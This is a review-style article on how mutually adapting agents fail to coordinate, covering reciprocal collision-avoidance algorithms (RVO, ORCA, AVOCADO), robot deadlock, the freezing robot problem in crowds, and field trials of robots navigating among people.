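*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) explains why being slow can be an advantage. If a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the filter has time to reach its best reply between the spammers' changes. The spammers can therefore choose their emails with that reply in mind, which makes them the leaders and the filter the follower. If the filter stays in place for months, the roles reverse. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) likewise found, in a trial with 20 people, that a faster-adapting machine shifted the outcome in the person's favour.

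But they also point out that changing the rates would not have moved the resting points if the people had been taking small downhill steps too. Speed matters more in a matching problem, because every sentence length that Ana and Ben share is an equilibrium, and their relative rates determine which one they reach. If Ana removes 0.1 of the gap each week and Ben removes 0.9, they settle on 11 words, close to where she began. This isn't obviously good for Ana, who may have wanted to end up nearer to Ben.

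### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for both parties to make smaller corrections. Many programs that train groups of AI agents update all the agents at once but limit how much each can change, an approach that *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) describes as standard. Smaller corrections take longer to close the gap. With a one-week delay and a + b at the safe value of 1/4, Ana and Ben need five more weeks to bring a gap of 10 words down to about one, and new errors build up meanwhile.

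They could instead make one correction and wait to see its full effect before making another. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that, for a simple class of problems, continual corrections based on delayed information do no better than correcting and waiting in this way. But an observer may mistake the waiting for a stall.

Agreeing on shares in advance is faster. If there is no delay, any two shares that add up to 100% close the gap in one step. However, the parties may remember the agreement differently. Suppose one should remove 70% of the gap and the other 30%. If both remove 70%, the gap shrinks to 40% of its size each week and changes sign. If both remove 30%, it shrinks at the same rate without changing sign. Either way, about 1% of the gap is left after five weeks. If they had agreed that one party would remove the whole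 gap and the other none of it, the same confusion would leave the gap at full size, because they would either swap positions or do nothing.

If one side stays fixed, the other faces an ordinary problem but must do all the adapting. In *Phase correction in violin ensemble performance*, Li, Ward and colleagues (2026) expected violinists to correct more when playing with a recording, which cannot adapt, than with a live partner. The fixed side also keeps any error in its position, though this need not matter if the position is good. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) studied devices that translate brain activity into cursor movements. They proved that, under their assumptions, letting user and device adapt to each other cannot beat the best fixed device with a user who learns it optimally, though somebody has to find that device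 beforehand.

Taking turns avoids making one side permanently responsible for correcting the mismatch. Nekoei and colleagues prove that if agents with a shared goal update one at a time, each choosing its best response to the others, their performance never falls and eventually levels off. But it may level off at a point where no agent can improve it alone, even though a joint change would. Turn-taking is also slow, because only one agent learns at a time. As a compromise, Nekoei and colleagues had one agent learn quickly while the others learned slowly, and rotated the fast role. On most of 12 test tasks, this worked better than either equal speeds or strict turns.

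## Robots avoiding robots: proofs and simulations

Engineers wrote the rule that a robot follows, whereas nobody can look up the rule Ana and Ben use to avoid each other. The engineers can therefore work out, and sometimes prove, what two robots with the same rule will do when they meet.

Many of these programs use the velocity obstacle, which the roboticists Fiorini and Shiller introduced in the 1990s. For a robot A near a moving object B, the velocity obstacle is the set of all velocities that would eventually make A hit B if B kept its present speed and direction. On a plot of possible velocities, it forms a wedge with its tip at B's own velocity. Many times a second, A measures B's position and velocity, works out the wedge, and picks a velocity outside it, preferably the one that leads most directly to A's goal. This works well if B is a crate on a conveyor belt, but it causes problems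 when B is another robot that is avoiding A.

### Full swerves and half swerves

Suppose two round robots, A and B, are each a metre across. They start ten metres apart, each driving straight at the other at 1 metre per second, so their centres would meet in five seconds. To pass without touching, they need a sideways gap of about a metre between their centres by then, which means separating at about 0.2 metres per second. A's program treats B's course as fixed, so A swerves to its right at the full 0.2. B runs the same program and swerves to its own right, in the opposite direction. They have picked compatible sides but are separating at 0.4 metres per second, twice as fast as they need to.

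At the next planning cycle, A finds that B is moving aside at 0.2, which is enough by itself to prevent a collision, so A turns back toward its goal. B makes the same calculation about A and turns back as well. They are then on a collision course again, so both swerve.

In *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008), Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha trace this oscillation to a symmetry in the definition of a velocity obstacle. If B's new velocity is safe against A's old one, then A's old velocity is safe against B's new one. So once both have swerved, both old courses look safe again.

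The robots eventually get past each other because they swerve half the time at twice the necessary rate, which averages out to about the right amount. *NH-TTC* (2019), a paper on a different kind of avoidance program, describes the same alternation, which continues jerkily until the robots pass each other.

Van den Berg and colleagues' remedy is for each robot to make half of the manoeuvre. A moves to the average of its current velocity and a safe one, rather than all the way to the safe one. If A's current velocity is v, a new velocity v′ is forbidden whenever 2v′ − v lies inside the velocity obstacle. The forbidden set, called the reciprocal velocity obstacle, is the velocity obstacle's wedge with its tip moved to the midpoint between the two robots' velocities.

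| Planning cycle | Full swerves: each robot's sideways speed | Full swerves: separation speed | Half swerves: each robot's sideways speed | Half swerves: separation speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With half swerves, turning back never looks safe, because B is moving aside at only 0.1, which isn't enough without A's contribution. Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots following this rule neither collide nor oscillate, as long as they pass on compatible sides. The proof also holds if the robots split the manoeuvre unequally, such as 80% and 20%, provided the shares add up to the whole (a total correction gain of 1, in feedback theory).

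Halving delays a robot in reaching a safe course if the other party doesn't avoid it, as with a crate. In *NH-TTC*, where each robot likewise moves halfway to the control it would ideally choose, the robot still reaches a safe course, but only after a few steps. In the example, it would swerve at 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175.

### Choosing a side

In the oscillation just described, the robots agree on which side to pass but swerve too far. Van den Berg and colleagues point out in a footnote that a reciprocal dance is fundamentally different. Halving the swerve does not stop such a dance, whether between robots or between people in a corridor.

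Two robots alone will take compatible sides if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one, because their choices are mirror images. But Snape, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* that in practice each robot picks the velocity closest to the one that leads to its goal, since otherwise it might never get there. A third robot may also block the closest choice. In either case the choices are no longer mirror images, and the robots may pick conflicting sides. Snape and colleagues show that the resulting oscillation can be stable, with both robots forever returning to their earlier velocities every second cycle.

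In their hybrid version, a robot that keeps to the correct side makes half of the manoeuvre, as before, but one that tries the other side has to make all of it. If A is already heading slightly to the right of the middle of the wedge, right counts as the correct side, and by symmetry the same is true for B. A robot may still occasionally go the wrong way, but the mistake no longer perpetuates itself.

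Snape and colleagues tried all three methods on five small wheeled robots, which started evenly spaced around a circle and had to cross to the opposite point. With plain velocity obstacles, oscillation made the robots' tracks uneven. With reciprocal velocity obstacles, the tracks were uneven only at the start, where the robots danced. With hybrid ones, the tracks were smooth all the way. The comparison has one set of tracks per method, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often each problem occurs. The test also relied on an overhead camera that located every robot to within a centimetre.

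Less accurate sensing might bring the oscillation back. If two robots disagree slightly about where they are, each may conclude that it is leaning toward a different side. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) proposed this hypothesis for small helicopters that locate each other with their own sensors.

### Predicting the other robot

Van den Berg and colleagues discuss an earlier method in which each robot predicts the other's response. Robot A chooses its velocity by predicting what B will do, given B's own prediction of A, and so on for a set number of steps. The chosen velocity can flip each time a step is added and never settle, much as Ana and Ben's choices at the doorway flipped with each extra level of reasoning.

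A later simulation produced full reciprocal dances. In *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018), the roboticist Alan Winfield describes two robots that each carried a simulator of their surroundings. Before every move, a robot predicted the paths and any collisions that would follow from each of its possible next actions, then chose one of those actions. Winfield's group had mostly given such a simulator to one robot at a time, and wanted to know what would happen if two robots with simulators approached each other like pedestrians on a pavement.

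The robots usually passed each other without trouble, but in somewhere between 10% and 20% of trials they danced. Their initial directions were partly random, and Winfield thought this almost certainly explained why only some trials went wrong. In the published example, the impasse ended at each robot's fifth turn, and the group was still trying to find out why. Winfield added that a student, Chen Yang, had just got the experiment working on small physical robots called e-pucks, but the article gives no results from them.

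Winfield also asked whether anyone had modelled the dance on a computer before. Someone probably had, since Snape and colleagues cite a 2000 master's thesis on simulated pedestrians for the term "reciprocal dance".

### When the other party's share is unknown

The best-known successor to these methods is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, or ORCA, which also has each robot make half of the avoiding manoeuvre. It replaces the wedge with a straight line, and each neighbour rules out every velocity on one side of its line. Finding the best remaining velocity is then a linear program, a standard kind of problem that a computer can solve very quickly even with thousands of neighbours. If no velocity is left, the robot takes the least unsafe one.

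Robots using ORCA can deadlock when their positions are too symmetrical. Each robot also makes half of the avoiding manoeuvre, which is only right if its neighbour makes the other half. Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues (2024) try to fix both problems in *AVOCADO*. Their program estimates the neighbour's share of the manoeuvre, α, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and has the robot make the remaining 1 − α. ORCA is the special case in which α is always 0.5.

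To estimate α, the robot first calculates the smallest change in the pair's relative velocity that would prevent the collision. It then measures how much of that change the neighbour has just made. A single measurement is noisy, so the program feeds it into an equation borrowed from models of how people form opinions:

do/dt = −d·o + d·A·tanh(a·o + c·e) + b.

Here o is the robot's current opinion, which is α rescaled to run from −1 (the neighbour is doing nothing) to 1 (the neighbour is doing everything), and e is the latest evidence. The bias b is a prior leaning, d sets how fast the opinion changes, and a and c weigh the existing opinion against the evidence. The attention A is close to 0 when the robots are far apart and rises as a collision approaches. While A is low, the opinion stays near its starting value. If there is no prior leaning, then once A passes 1/a the neutral position becomes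 unstable, and the opinion tips one way or the other. So the robot has to make up its mind before impact. (Other researchers use the same mathematics to choose a side when a robot passes a person.)

In head-on simulations, a robot's starting estimate of how much the other would help affected whether they collided. A robot that started by expecting a lot of help ran into a mover that gave none. A robot that started by expecting almost no help collided with another robot running the same program, because it set out to do nearly all of the avoiding while its partner was avoiding too, and its estimate took too long to recover. A robot that started from an even split avoided both kinds of neighbour.

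The program solves the symmetry problem by adding a tiny random error to the neighbour's measured velocity and removing it as a collision gets close. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues ran simulations with up to 25 movers, 128 times for each combination of settings. AVOCADO had the highest success rate overall. Robots using ORCA deadlocked and failed in every circle scenario where all the movers were cooperative. Robots using a planner that had learned by trial and error took irregular paths and collided, probably because of reciprocal dances.

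These simulated robots could immediately move in any direction, which most real ones can't. *Adaptive Optimal Collision Avoidance of Dynamic Agents for Differential-Drive Robots* (Martinez-Baselga, Lanaspa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with robots that have two driven wheels and must turn before moving sideways. It also tested versions of both programs that take this limit into account. For 20 movers, the table gives collisions as a percentage of the maximum possible.

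| Scenario | ORCA | AVOCADO | ORCA with wheel limits | AVOCADO with wheel limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative, quick turning | 17.6 | 13.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half ignore the robots, quick turning | 28.7 | 27.6 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Half ignore the robots, slow turning | 91.7 | 89.1 | 31.2 | 25.6 |

Estimating the neighbour's cooperation made little difference while the program was wrong about what its own robot could do. Correcting that error brought a large improvement, and the estimate then added a sizeable further gain. However, the corrected program's caution slowed the robots. When all the movers were cooperative but could turn only slowly, robots with the corrected AVOCADO took more than five times as long per metre as those with the original, counting only the robots that arrived without a collision.

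### Stopping at the safety margin

The deadlocks in the circle scenarios appeared in simulations. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022) prove in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* that, with another common type of controller, certain starting positions always lead to deadlock.

Each robot has a preferred velocity that points at its goal, and a safety rule that can override it. The rule uses a control barrier function, which measures how safe the robots' current positions are. For two robots at distance D with a required margin S, the function is h = D² − S², and h may not fall faster than γh, where γ is a constant. So the robots can approach quickly when they are far apart, more slowly as they get closer, and not at all at the margin. The rule divides this restriction equally between the two robots. At every moment, each robot takes the permitted velocity closest to its preferred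 one.

Now put two robots on a straight line with their goals, so that each robot's goal lies beyond the other robot. At first both drive at their preferred velocities. Then the safety rule begins to restrict one of them, and a little later it restricts the other too. From then on, the gap changes at the rate

dD/dt = −γ(D² − S²) / 2D.

With a margin of 1 metre and γ equal to 1 per second, the gap closes at 0.75 metres per second when the robots are 2 metres apart and at about 0.1 metres per second when they are 1.1 metres apart. At 1 metre they stop and stay stopped. The calculation never produces a sideways movement, because the permitted velocity closest to straight ahead at full speed is straight ahead at a lower speed, and finally zero.

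The strength of each robot's pull toward its goal doesn't appear in the equation, so making one robot's pull much stronger than the other's won't prevent the deadlock. Siebinga's simulated walkers never danced when one was more cautious than the other, because they could step aside and the difference in caution determined which one did. On Grover and colleagues' line, neither robot ever steps aside, so a difference between them can't resolve the deadlock that way.

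The practical risk of deadlock depends on the number of robots. Two robots deadlock only when they are exactly in line with both goals, and Grover and colleagues prove that these positions have measure zero, so a random position has no chance of being one of them. With two real robots, sensor noise made this alignment so hard to achieve that the researchers had to start the robots in a deadlock to study it. Three real robots did deadlock when they started from the corners of an equilateral triangle and headed for the opposite points, and a person had to free them.

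A small random push would get the robots moving again, but the controller that trapped them would still be running and could trap them again. Grover and colleagues therefore wrote a separate procedure. When the robots have nearly stopped before reaching their goals, a second controller moves them around their common centre, exactly the margin apart, until they have changed places. The robots then head for their goals as usual, which takes them away from each other, and the researchers prove that for two robots the deadlock cannot return. The procedure works because all the robots circle in the same direction, a rule they need to have before they meet, like keeping right in a corridor.

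### Fleets

Larger groups can get stuck in many more ways. Grover and colleagues count one deadlocked arrangement for two robots, four for three robots and 18 for four robots. Their procedure for breaking deadlocks covers only groups of two and three, so a warehouse full of robots needs a more general method.

One approach is to give robots priorities, so that it is always clear which one backs off. According to Grover and colleagues, Duhaut and others showed in 2007 that robots cannot avoid deadlock without sharing some information about the overall situation, and proposed combining random moves with a priority rule. In a 2001 scheme, robots inserted waits into their planned paths. If they still deadlocked, each looked for an alternative path until the blockage cleared.

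Robots can also learn what to do by trial and error, an approach called reinforcement learning. Müller compared it with rule-based methods on simulated layouts that included narrow corridors, passages and warehouse aisles. The learned behaviour did better in complex, congested layouts, especially when the robots trained together and then acted separately. In simple or spacious layouts, fixed rules remained competitive and needed less computing. One plausible reason joint training helps is that it gives the robots a shared history in which to settle on something like a convention.

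A fleet operator can impose either solution, because every robot in the building runs software that the operator chose.

### A car that brakes against its driver

The results are different when one of the controllers is a person. Johnson simulated a car with automatic braking that a human driver held at full throttle toward a stationary cyclist, as someone asleep at the wheel might. The system braked whenever it calculated that the car would otherwise be unable to stop in time. Each time braking made the car safe again, the throttle took over until the system had to brake once more, so the car's speed rose and fell as it neared the cyclist.

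The system used a simplified model of the car that braked at a constant 90% of the maximum possible deceleration, which should have left some room for error. But the simulated car did not behave exactly like the model, and in the run without further precautions it hit the cyclist.

Two precautions prevented the collision. One was to assume braking at 80% of the maximum. The other, which Johnson recommends, was to tighten the limits on the driver's commands as the car got closer. This let the car go faster for most of the way and then kept it slow and well clear of the cyclist near the end, whereas with the weaker braking assumption it kept up a fairly high speed until it was close.

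Johnson calls this a colliding reciprocal dance, though nobody is giving way. The cyclist is standing still and the driver isn't reacting, so the alternation is between one car's throttle and brake.

### People do not run the program

Most of the proofs above depend on the other party following the same rule. A robot that makes half of the swerve needed to avoid a collision relies on the other party to make the rest, but a person may make the whole swerve, make none of it, or start and then change their mind. People also react more slowly than robots. Snape and colleagues' robots updated their velocities 30 times a second, so they would replan 15 times in the half-second that Siebinga allows a walker to notice a change.

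The simulated rates don't apply to people either. Winfield's robots danced in 10 to 20% of trials because of their program and starting positions. Two copies of a program are more alike than any two pedestrians, which should make dances more common among robots. Pedestrians can also wave each other through, and they often share a habit of keeping to one side. These simulations don't show which difference matters more.

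Simulations of mixed groups don't settle the question either. The uncooperative movers in the AVOCADO tests ignored the robots completely, and real people are rarely that consistent. The researchers also tried the program with people. In 33 runs, three robots shared an arena six metres square with up to three pedestrians at a time, 19 in all, who knew where to go but had no instructions about how to treat the robots. In one run, a pedestrian stepped out of a robot's way, and the robot carried on straight ahead without oscillating. In another, the pedestrians made no allowance for the robots, which did all the avoiding. In the smaller trial in 2026, with three robots and two pedestrians, there were no collisions even when the pedestrians blocked the robots' way. These results are encouraging, but neither trial tested a rival program with the same people, so ORCA might have done just as well.

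AVOCADO also estimates cooperation from movement alone. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a neighbour who is unwilling to make room from one who is avoiding somebody else. The opposite error seems possible too. If a pedestrian swerves around a friend and happens to move out of the robot's path, the program may count that as cooperation and leave more of the next manoeuvre to the pedestrian, who may not have noticed the robot.

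## Robots in crowds: the freezing robot problem and its field test

A robot crossing a busy dining hall meets many people at once, none of whom run its program. It can forecast where each person will walk and plan a path through the remaining space. In a dense enough crowd, though, the planner classifies every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) calls this the freezing robot problem and points out that a workable path usually exists. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) includes a form of oscillation among the needless manoeuvres, in which the robot switches back and forth between two directions.

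Freezing can be a mutual yielding failure, in which people stop to let the robot through while it waits for them to clear the way, and they all end up in a deadlock. If people walk past the robot instead, only the robot is stuck.

### Why better forecasts are not enough

Trautman and Krause (2010) argued in *Unfreezing the robot* that forecasting each person's movement more precisely would not cure freezing, because a crowd often makes room for someone only as that person approaches. Many engineers tried to improve these forecasts because uncertainty seemed the obvious cause of freezing. A forecast gets vaguer the further ahead it reaches, so the region where a person might be in a few seconds can cover much of a corridor, and a handful of such regions can cover all of it.

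Suppose that three people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast and evenly spaced down a corridor 3 metres wide. They leave four gaps of 0.375 metres, and a robot coming the other way needs 0.7 metres. If they hold their lines, the robot has no path, even with a perfect forecast of their movements. But if they close up until three of the gaps are 0.2 metres, the fourth grows to 0.9 metres and the robot fits. The sidesteps are small. To open the wide gap between the first and second walkers, the second moves 0.35 metres and the other two move 0.175 metres each.

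In Trautman's general version of the argument, the robot knows everyone's path exactly and chooses its own to minimize length plus a penalty for each collision. Because the other paths are fixed, an extra person can only take space away, and in a room of fixed size the lowest achievable total eventually rises without limit as people are added. Uncertainty makes the problem worse by blocking more space, but the problem occurs even without it.

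A robot can get through a denser crowd when people make room for it, but a dense enough crowd will still stop it. If a fourth person joined the row and everyone still kept gaps of 0.2 metres, only 0.2 metres would remain for the robot.

### Forecasting the robot along with the crowd

To allow for people's reactions, Trautman treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everyone's movements together. The method, called interacting Gaussian processes, is a cooperation model, meaning it predicts how people will move, including how they will make room for the robot. Trautman rejects the assumption that everyone gives way to whatever path the robot picks, because it treats the robot as if it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

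The program starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, which here are paths across the floor. The program learns from recordings how people tend to walk, updates each forecast with every new sighting, and treats a person's destination as a sighting at the end of the path.

Next, the program draws one possible path for everyone, including the robot, and gives the combination a weight. For each pair at each time step, the weight contains the factor

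1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²).

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α sets how much closeness lowers the factor. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of h, and 0.87 at twice that distance. The program multiplies all the factors, so a combination of paths in which any two nearly touch gets a very low weight.

After many draws, the program picks the most probable combination of paths, and the robot takes the first step of its own path. Then the program takes new sightings and repeats the calculation.

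An example with made-up figures shows how this could unfreeze the robot in the corridor. Suppose each walker's forecast allows a sideways drift with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The three sidesteps together are then only about 36% as likely as all three people holding their lines. But if they held their lines, a robot squeezing between the first two would have its centre 0.44 metres from each of theirs, compared with 0.7 metres in the widened gap. If h is also 0.3 metres, two time steps that close are enough to make the widened gap the more probable outcome, so the robot heads for the gap before it opens.

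If a walker keeps straight on as the robot gets near, the robot's observations eventually outweigh its assumption that the walker will cooperate, and it steers around them. The model is less useful for choosing a side. When two movers meet head-on, it gives equal probability to passing on the left and on the right, which Trautman compares to two people switching from one side to the other as they try not to collide. Even if the robot is right that the other person will cooperate, it can still pick the wrong side.

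### The dining hall trial

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the model at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. Usually, five to thirty diners were present. They received no instructions, but signs at the doors warned them about the robot.

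At first the robot was a camera on a stand with a laptop on top, and diners hardly noticed it except in the thinnest crowds. The researchers built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, but the program received only the five tracks most likely to lead to a collision, which is roughly what a robot's own sensors might provide.

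In about three months, the researchers attempted around 800 runs and completed 488. They compared several ways of driving the robot. A non-cooperative planner forecast each person's movements in detail but assumed that nobody would react to the robot. Two cooperative planners used interacting Gaussian processes, one with a single destination for each person and the other with several possible ones. A reactive planner drove straight toward the goal and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. Six people also drove the robot by remote control, in 85 runs.

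An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. The researchers counted such runs as unsafe, so the percentages below are not collision rates.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

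The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the better cooperative planner, but it also faced denser crowds. The last column, which is not in the paper, adjusts for this by applying each planner's failure rate at each crowd density to the mix of densities the non-cooperative planner faced. After this adjustment, the non-cooperative planner is still unsafe about twice as often, which is a large difference. However, the adjustment relies on only five runs of the better cooperative planner in the densest crowds, all of them unsafe.

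The non-cooperative planner found no safe way through the crowd and tended to creep along the walls, but the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely. The reactive planner was never unsafe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. It could only drive forward in a straight line, so a more agile reactive planner might have handled denser crowds.

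Trautman and colleagues report that the better cooperative planner performed comparably with the human drivers in crowds of nearly 1 person per square metre. That claim fits the planner's speed better than its safety. It reached the goal nearly as quickly as the human drivers at most densities, but above 0.8 people per square metre both it and the non-cooperative planner failed consistently. The human drivers did better than the planners at every density, although the researchers counted human drivers as safe by definition.

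The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot on every run, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably influenced the crowd. Because this was true for every planner, it makes the individual percentages more doubtful than the comparison between planners. The researchers also tried reciprocal velocity obstacles, the half-swerve method from robot-to-robot avoidance, but left it out of the comparison because noisy tracking made the robot erratic, and the robot sometimes failed to respond to one person walking straight at it.

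When its way was blocked, the cooperative robot turned on the spot to look for another route. The researchers thought people would understand this more easily than a complete stop, like the one Brown and colleagues later filmed at an airport. One diner worked out what the robot was doing and moved with it, always staying in front. The researchers called this the "robot dance", although it was not reciprocal, because only the robot was trying to get past.

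### Doing without people's help

Diners at one university often made room for a conspicuous robot in a sun hat, but a robot that counts on this could impose on people who would rather not move, or run into people who haven't seen it. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021) notes that people often expect cooperation when they walk, but that some pedestrians are looking at their phones or in a rush. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, writes that a robot is overcautious if it underestimates cooperation and overaggressive if it overestimates it.

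*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tried to reduce freezing without assuming any cooperation from pedestrians. The Frozone program uses a depth camera to identify pedestrians who are likely to move closer to the robot, predicts where they will be a moment later, and draws a boundary around those positions. If the robot is about to enter this zone, it either makes the smallest turn that keeps it out or heads for the spot the nearest pedestrian is about to leave, so as to pass behind them.

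In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked toward the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it. The robot got stuck or oscillated for more than ten seconds every time with each of three earlier programs, but never with Frozone. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 60% of attempts with Frozone and 40% with the best of the other programs.

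The first test suits Frozone because a pedestrian who stops suddenly will not make room. But early detours need free space, and the corridor with three people abreast has none. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues intended Frozone for crowds of up to 1 person per square metre, and above that density they hand control to a program that learned by trial and error. They concede that no detour can completely rule out freezing unless people cooperate. People generally cooperated in their trials with real robots, which made the task easier.

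Another option is for the robot to find and follow people going its way, so that the person in front opens the gap. *HiCrowd* (2026) tested this method with recorded and synthetic crowds. It greatly reduced freezing, while other programs tended to get stuck against dense oncoming flows. The method works only while there is someone suitable to follow.

### People with aims of their own

Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) defend cooperative planning in *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* but accept part of the objection. They argue that many earlier planners assumed cooperation by looking for the best combined movement as if the robot and the people shared a single aim. In their own planner, each party separately tries to avoid collisions while staying close to the path it would otherwise have taken.

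The planner starts by assigning a probability to each party's possible paths. It then repeatedly lowers the probability of paths that risk a collision with the others' likely paths. In tests with four to eight parties, the probabilities settled within ten rounds. The result is a mixed equilibrium, which leaves each person a range of possible paths. Some other game-based planners predict one exact path for each person. Sun and colleagues consider this too assertive because people are so unpredictable.

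At the doorway, two selfish people playing a mixed equilibrium both waited more than half the time. The robot has an advantage over them because it can watch what people do and recalculate several times a second. But the equilibrium exists only in the robot's program, and people don't have to follow the strategy it assigns them.

Sun and colleagues tested the planner by replaying recordings of real pedestrians around a simulated robot. In 33 episodes averaging 44 pedestrians each, the robot had one collision and never froze. It had 37 collisions with the same basic route planner but no equilibrium calculation, and 15 with ORCA. The recorded people could not react to the robot, so its assumption that they would cooperate was false throughout, and the low collision count suggests that frequent replanning can make up for that. However, the test could not have produced a mutual yielding failure,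 because the pedestrians could not yield to the robot. It was also a weak test of freezing, because none of the programs froze more than once.

The planner performed worse when the simulated pedestrians did react. With five pedestrians using ORCA to avoid others, the robot collided in 18 of 100 runs. A robot that also used ORCA never collided but took nearly two seconds longer on average. It had the advantage of following the same rule as the pedestrians.

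Sun and colleagues sent a four-legged robot through groups of four to ten real people. In ten runs, it neither froze nor collided with anyone. They had told the people to treat it as "a walking person or dog", and strangers without that advice might have been less accommodating. They also tested no other planner for comparison.

### When people do not return the favour

Khambhaita and Alami (2017), in *Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity*, argued that planning for cooperation matters most in tight spaces, where people help each other get past. Nine years later, Alami worked on an experiment in which people in a tight space gave robots little help.

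*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes that experiment. Eighty people worked in pairs in a space 3.5 metres square, building towers of coloured blocks at small tables while a robot drove from table to table. Each pair did this five times. The robot's controller stayed the same, but its way of forecasting people's movements changed. It ignored them, assumed they would stand still, assumed they would keep their current speed and direction, or used one of two models that allow for cooperation. One model had learned from recordings of pedestrians, and the other, CoHAN, planned the people's paths and the robot's together.

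The team was less productive when forecasts had smaller average errors. Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same average error could contain very different mistakes. For example, a robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to pass in front of them and end up in their way. These results fit Trautman and Krause's view that better individual forecasts are not the cure, although their argument was about dense crowds and this test involved two people in a small room.

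The cooperation models did not help the team either, since people and robot together got less done with each model than when the robot ignored people. To find out why, the researchers estimated how much each side did to avoid collisions. On their scale, a positive score means moving out of the other's way and a negative score means moving further into it.

| Site | Robot's weight | Robot's score toward people | People's score toward robot |
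|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 25 kg | 0.03 | -0.04 |
| Toulouse | 227 kg | 0.18 | 0.02 |

People made less effort than the robot at both sites, and in Michigan they were slightly uncooperative on average. They often ignored the small robot and reached around it to place their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck near a table and kept blocking someone's work. CoHAN assumes that both sides make equal efforts, which was untrue here. The larger robot may have got more cooperation because it was harder to ignore, but the participants at the two sites also differed in age and perhaps in culture, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of size.

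The robot that ignored people may have done so well because it never adjusted to them. When two parties keep adjusting to each other, the oscillation or deadlock can end if one of them stops. The robot was also limited to 0.3 metres per second, which gave people plenty of time to get out of its way. But people had to do all the avoiding, and they reported more discomfort than with the learned cooperation model.

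These results are stronger evidence against assuming that people and robots split the work of avoiding each other evenly than against modelling cooperation at all. A robot could estimate each person's share as it moves, as AVOCADO does, so that it doesn't rely on help it won't get. It would still have to avoid teaching people that it always gives way, since some pedestrians take advantage of that.

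### Denser crowds than in training

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues also drove real robots through indoor crowds of more than 2 people per square metre, about twice the highest density in the dining hall, but the success and freezing rates they report come from simulation. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, also used simulation to measure how often a robot gets through crowds of about that density. They trained a program by trial and error with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3-by-3-metre arena, then tested it with up to 21. With 21 pedestrians, the density was 2.3 people per square metre, nearly three times the level above which the dining hall planners consistently failed.

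A program trained in one crowd can fail in a denser one because its inputs are unlike any in its training. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their program a fixed number of slots for the nearest pedestrians, ordered by distance, plus a short summary of the rest of the crowd. They also adjusted the training rewards so that the penalty for being close to people did not grow with the size of the crowd, because a growing penalty might have taught the robot to freeze.

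With 21 pedestrians, the robot running the new program reached its goal without touching anyone in 86% of runs, and it was stationary less than 1% of the time. In nearly all of the other runs, it still reached its goal but collided at least once on the way, which in a real crowd could be worse than freezing. A robot using ORCA reached its goal without a collision in 75% of runs and froze more often, even though it knew everyone's exact position and velocity.

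The simulated pedestrians followed a fixed rule, but Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether that rule made them avoid the robot. If they didn't avoid it, the robot learned to move between pedestrians who ignored it, and no mutual yielding could occur in the simulation. If they did, the robot learned to rely on as much avoidance as the rule produced, and the people in Michigan might have avoided it less.

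## Experiments with pairs of people

Researchers have asked pairs of volunteers to walk straight at each other in a laboratory to find out how often real people get stuck. Simulations can't establish this because programmers decide how much room simulated pedestrians make. Other researchers have had pairs tap their fingers in time with each other, a task with no side to choose, in which both partners keep correcting the same error.

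### Walking to a beat

Honma and colleagues paired 34 students with strangers of the same sex and had the two people in each pair walk toward each other along a centre line. For the first 80 centimetres, each walker had to tread on marked spots in time with two ticks a second from headphones, while looking at the other's face. After four steps they came to a free zone, either 20 or 200 centimetres long, where they could step wherever they needed to get past each other before returning to the line.

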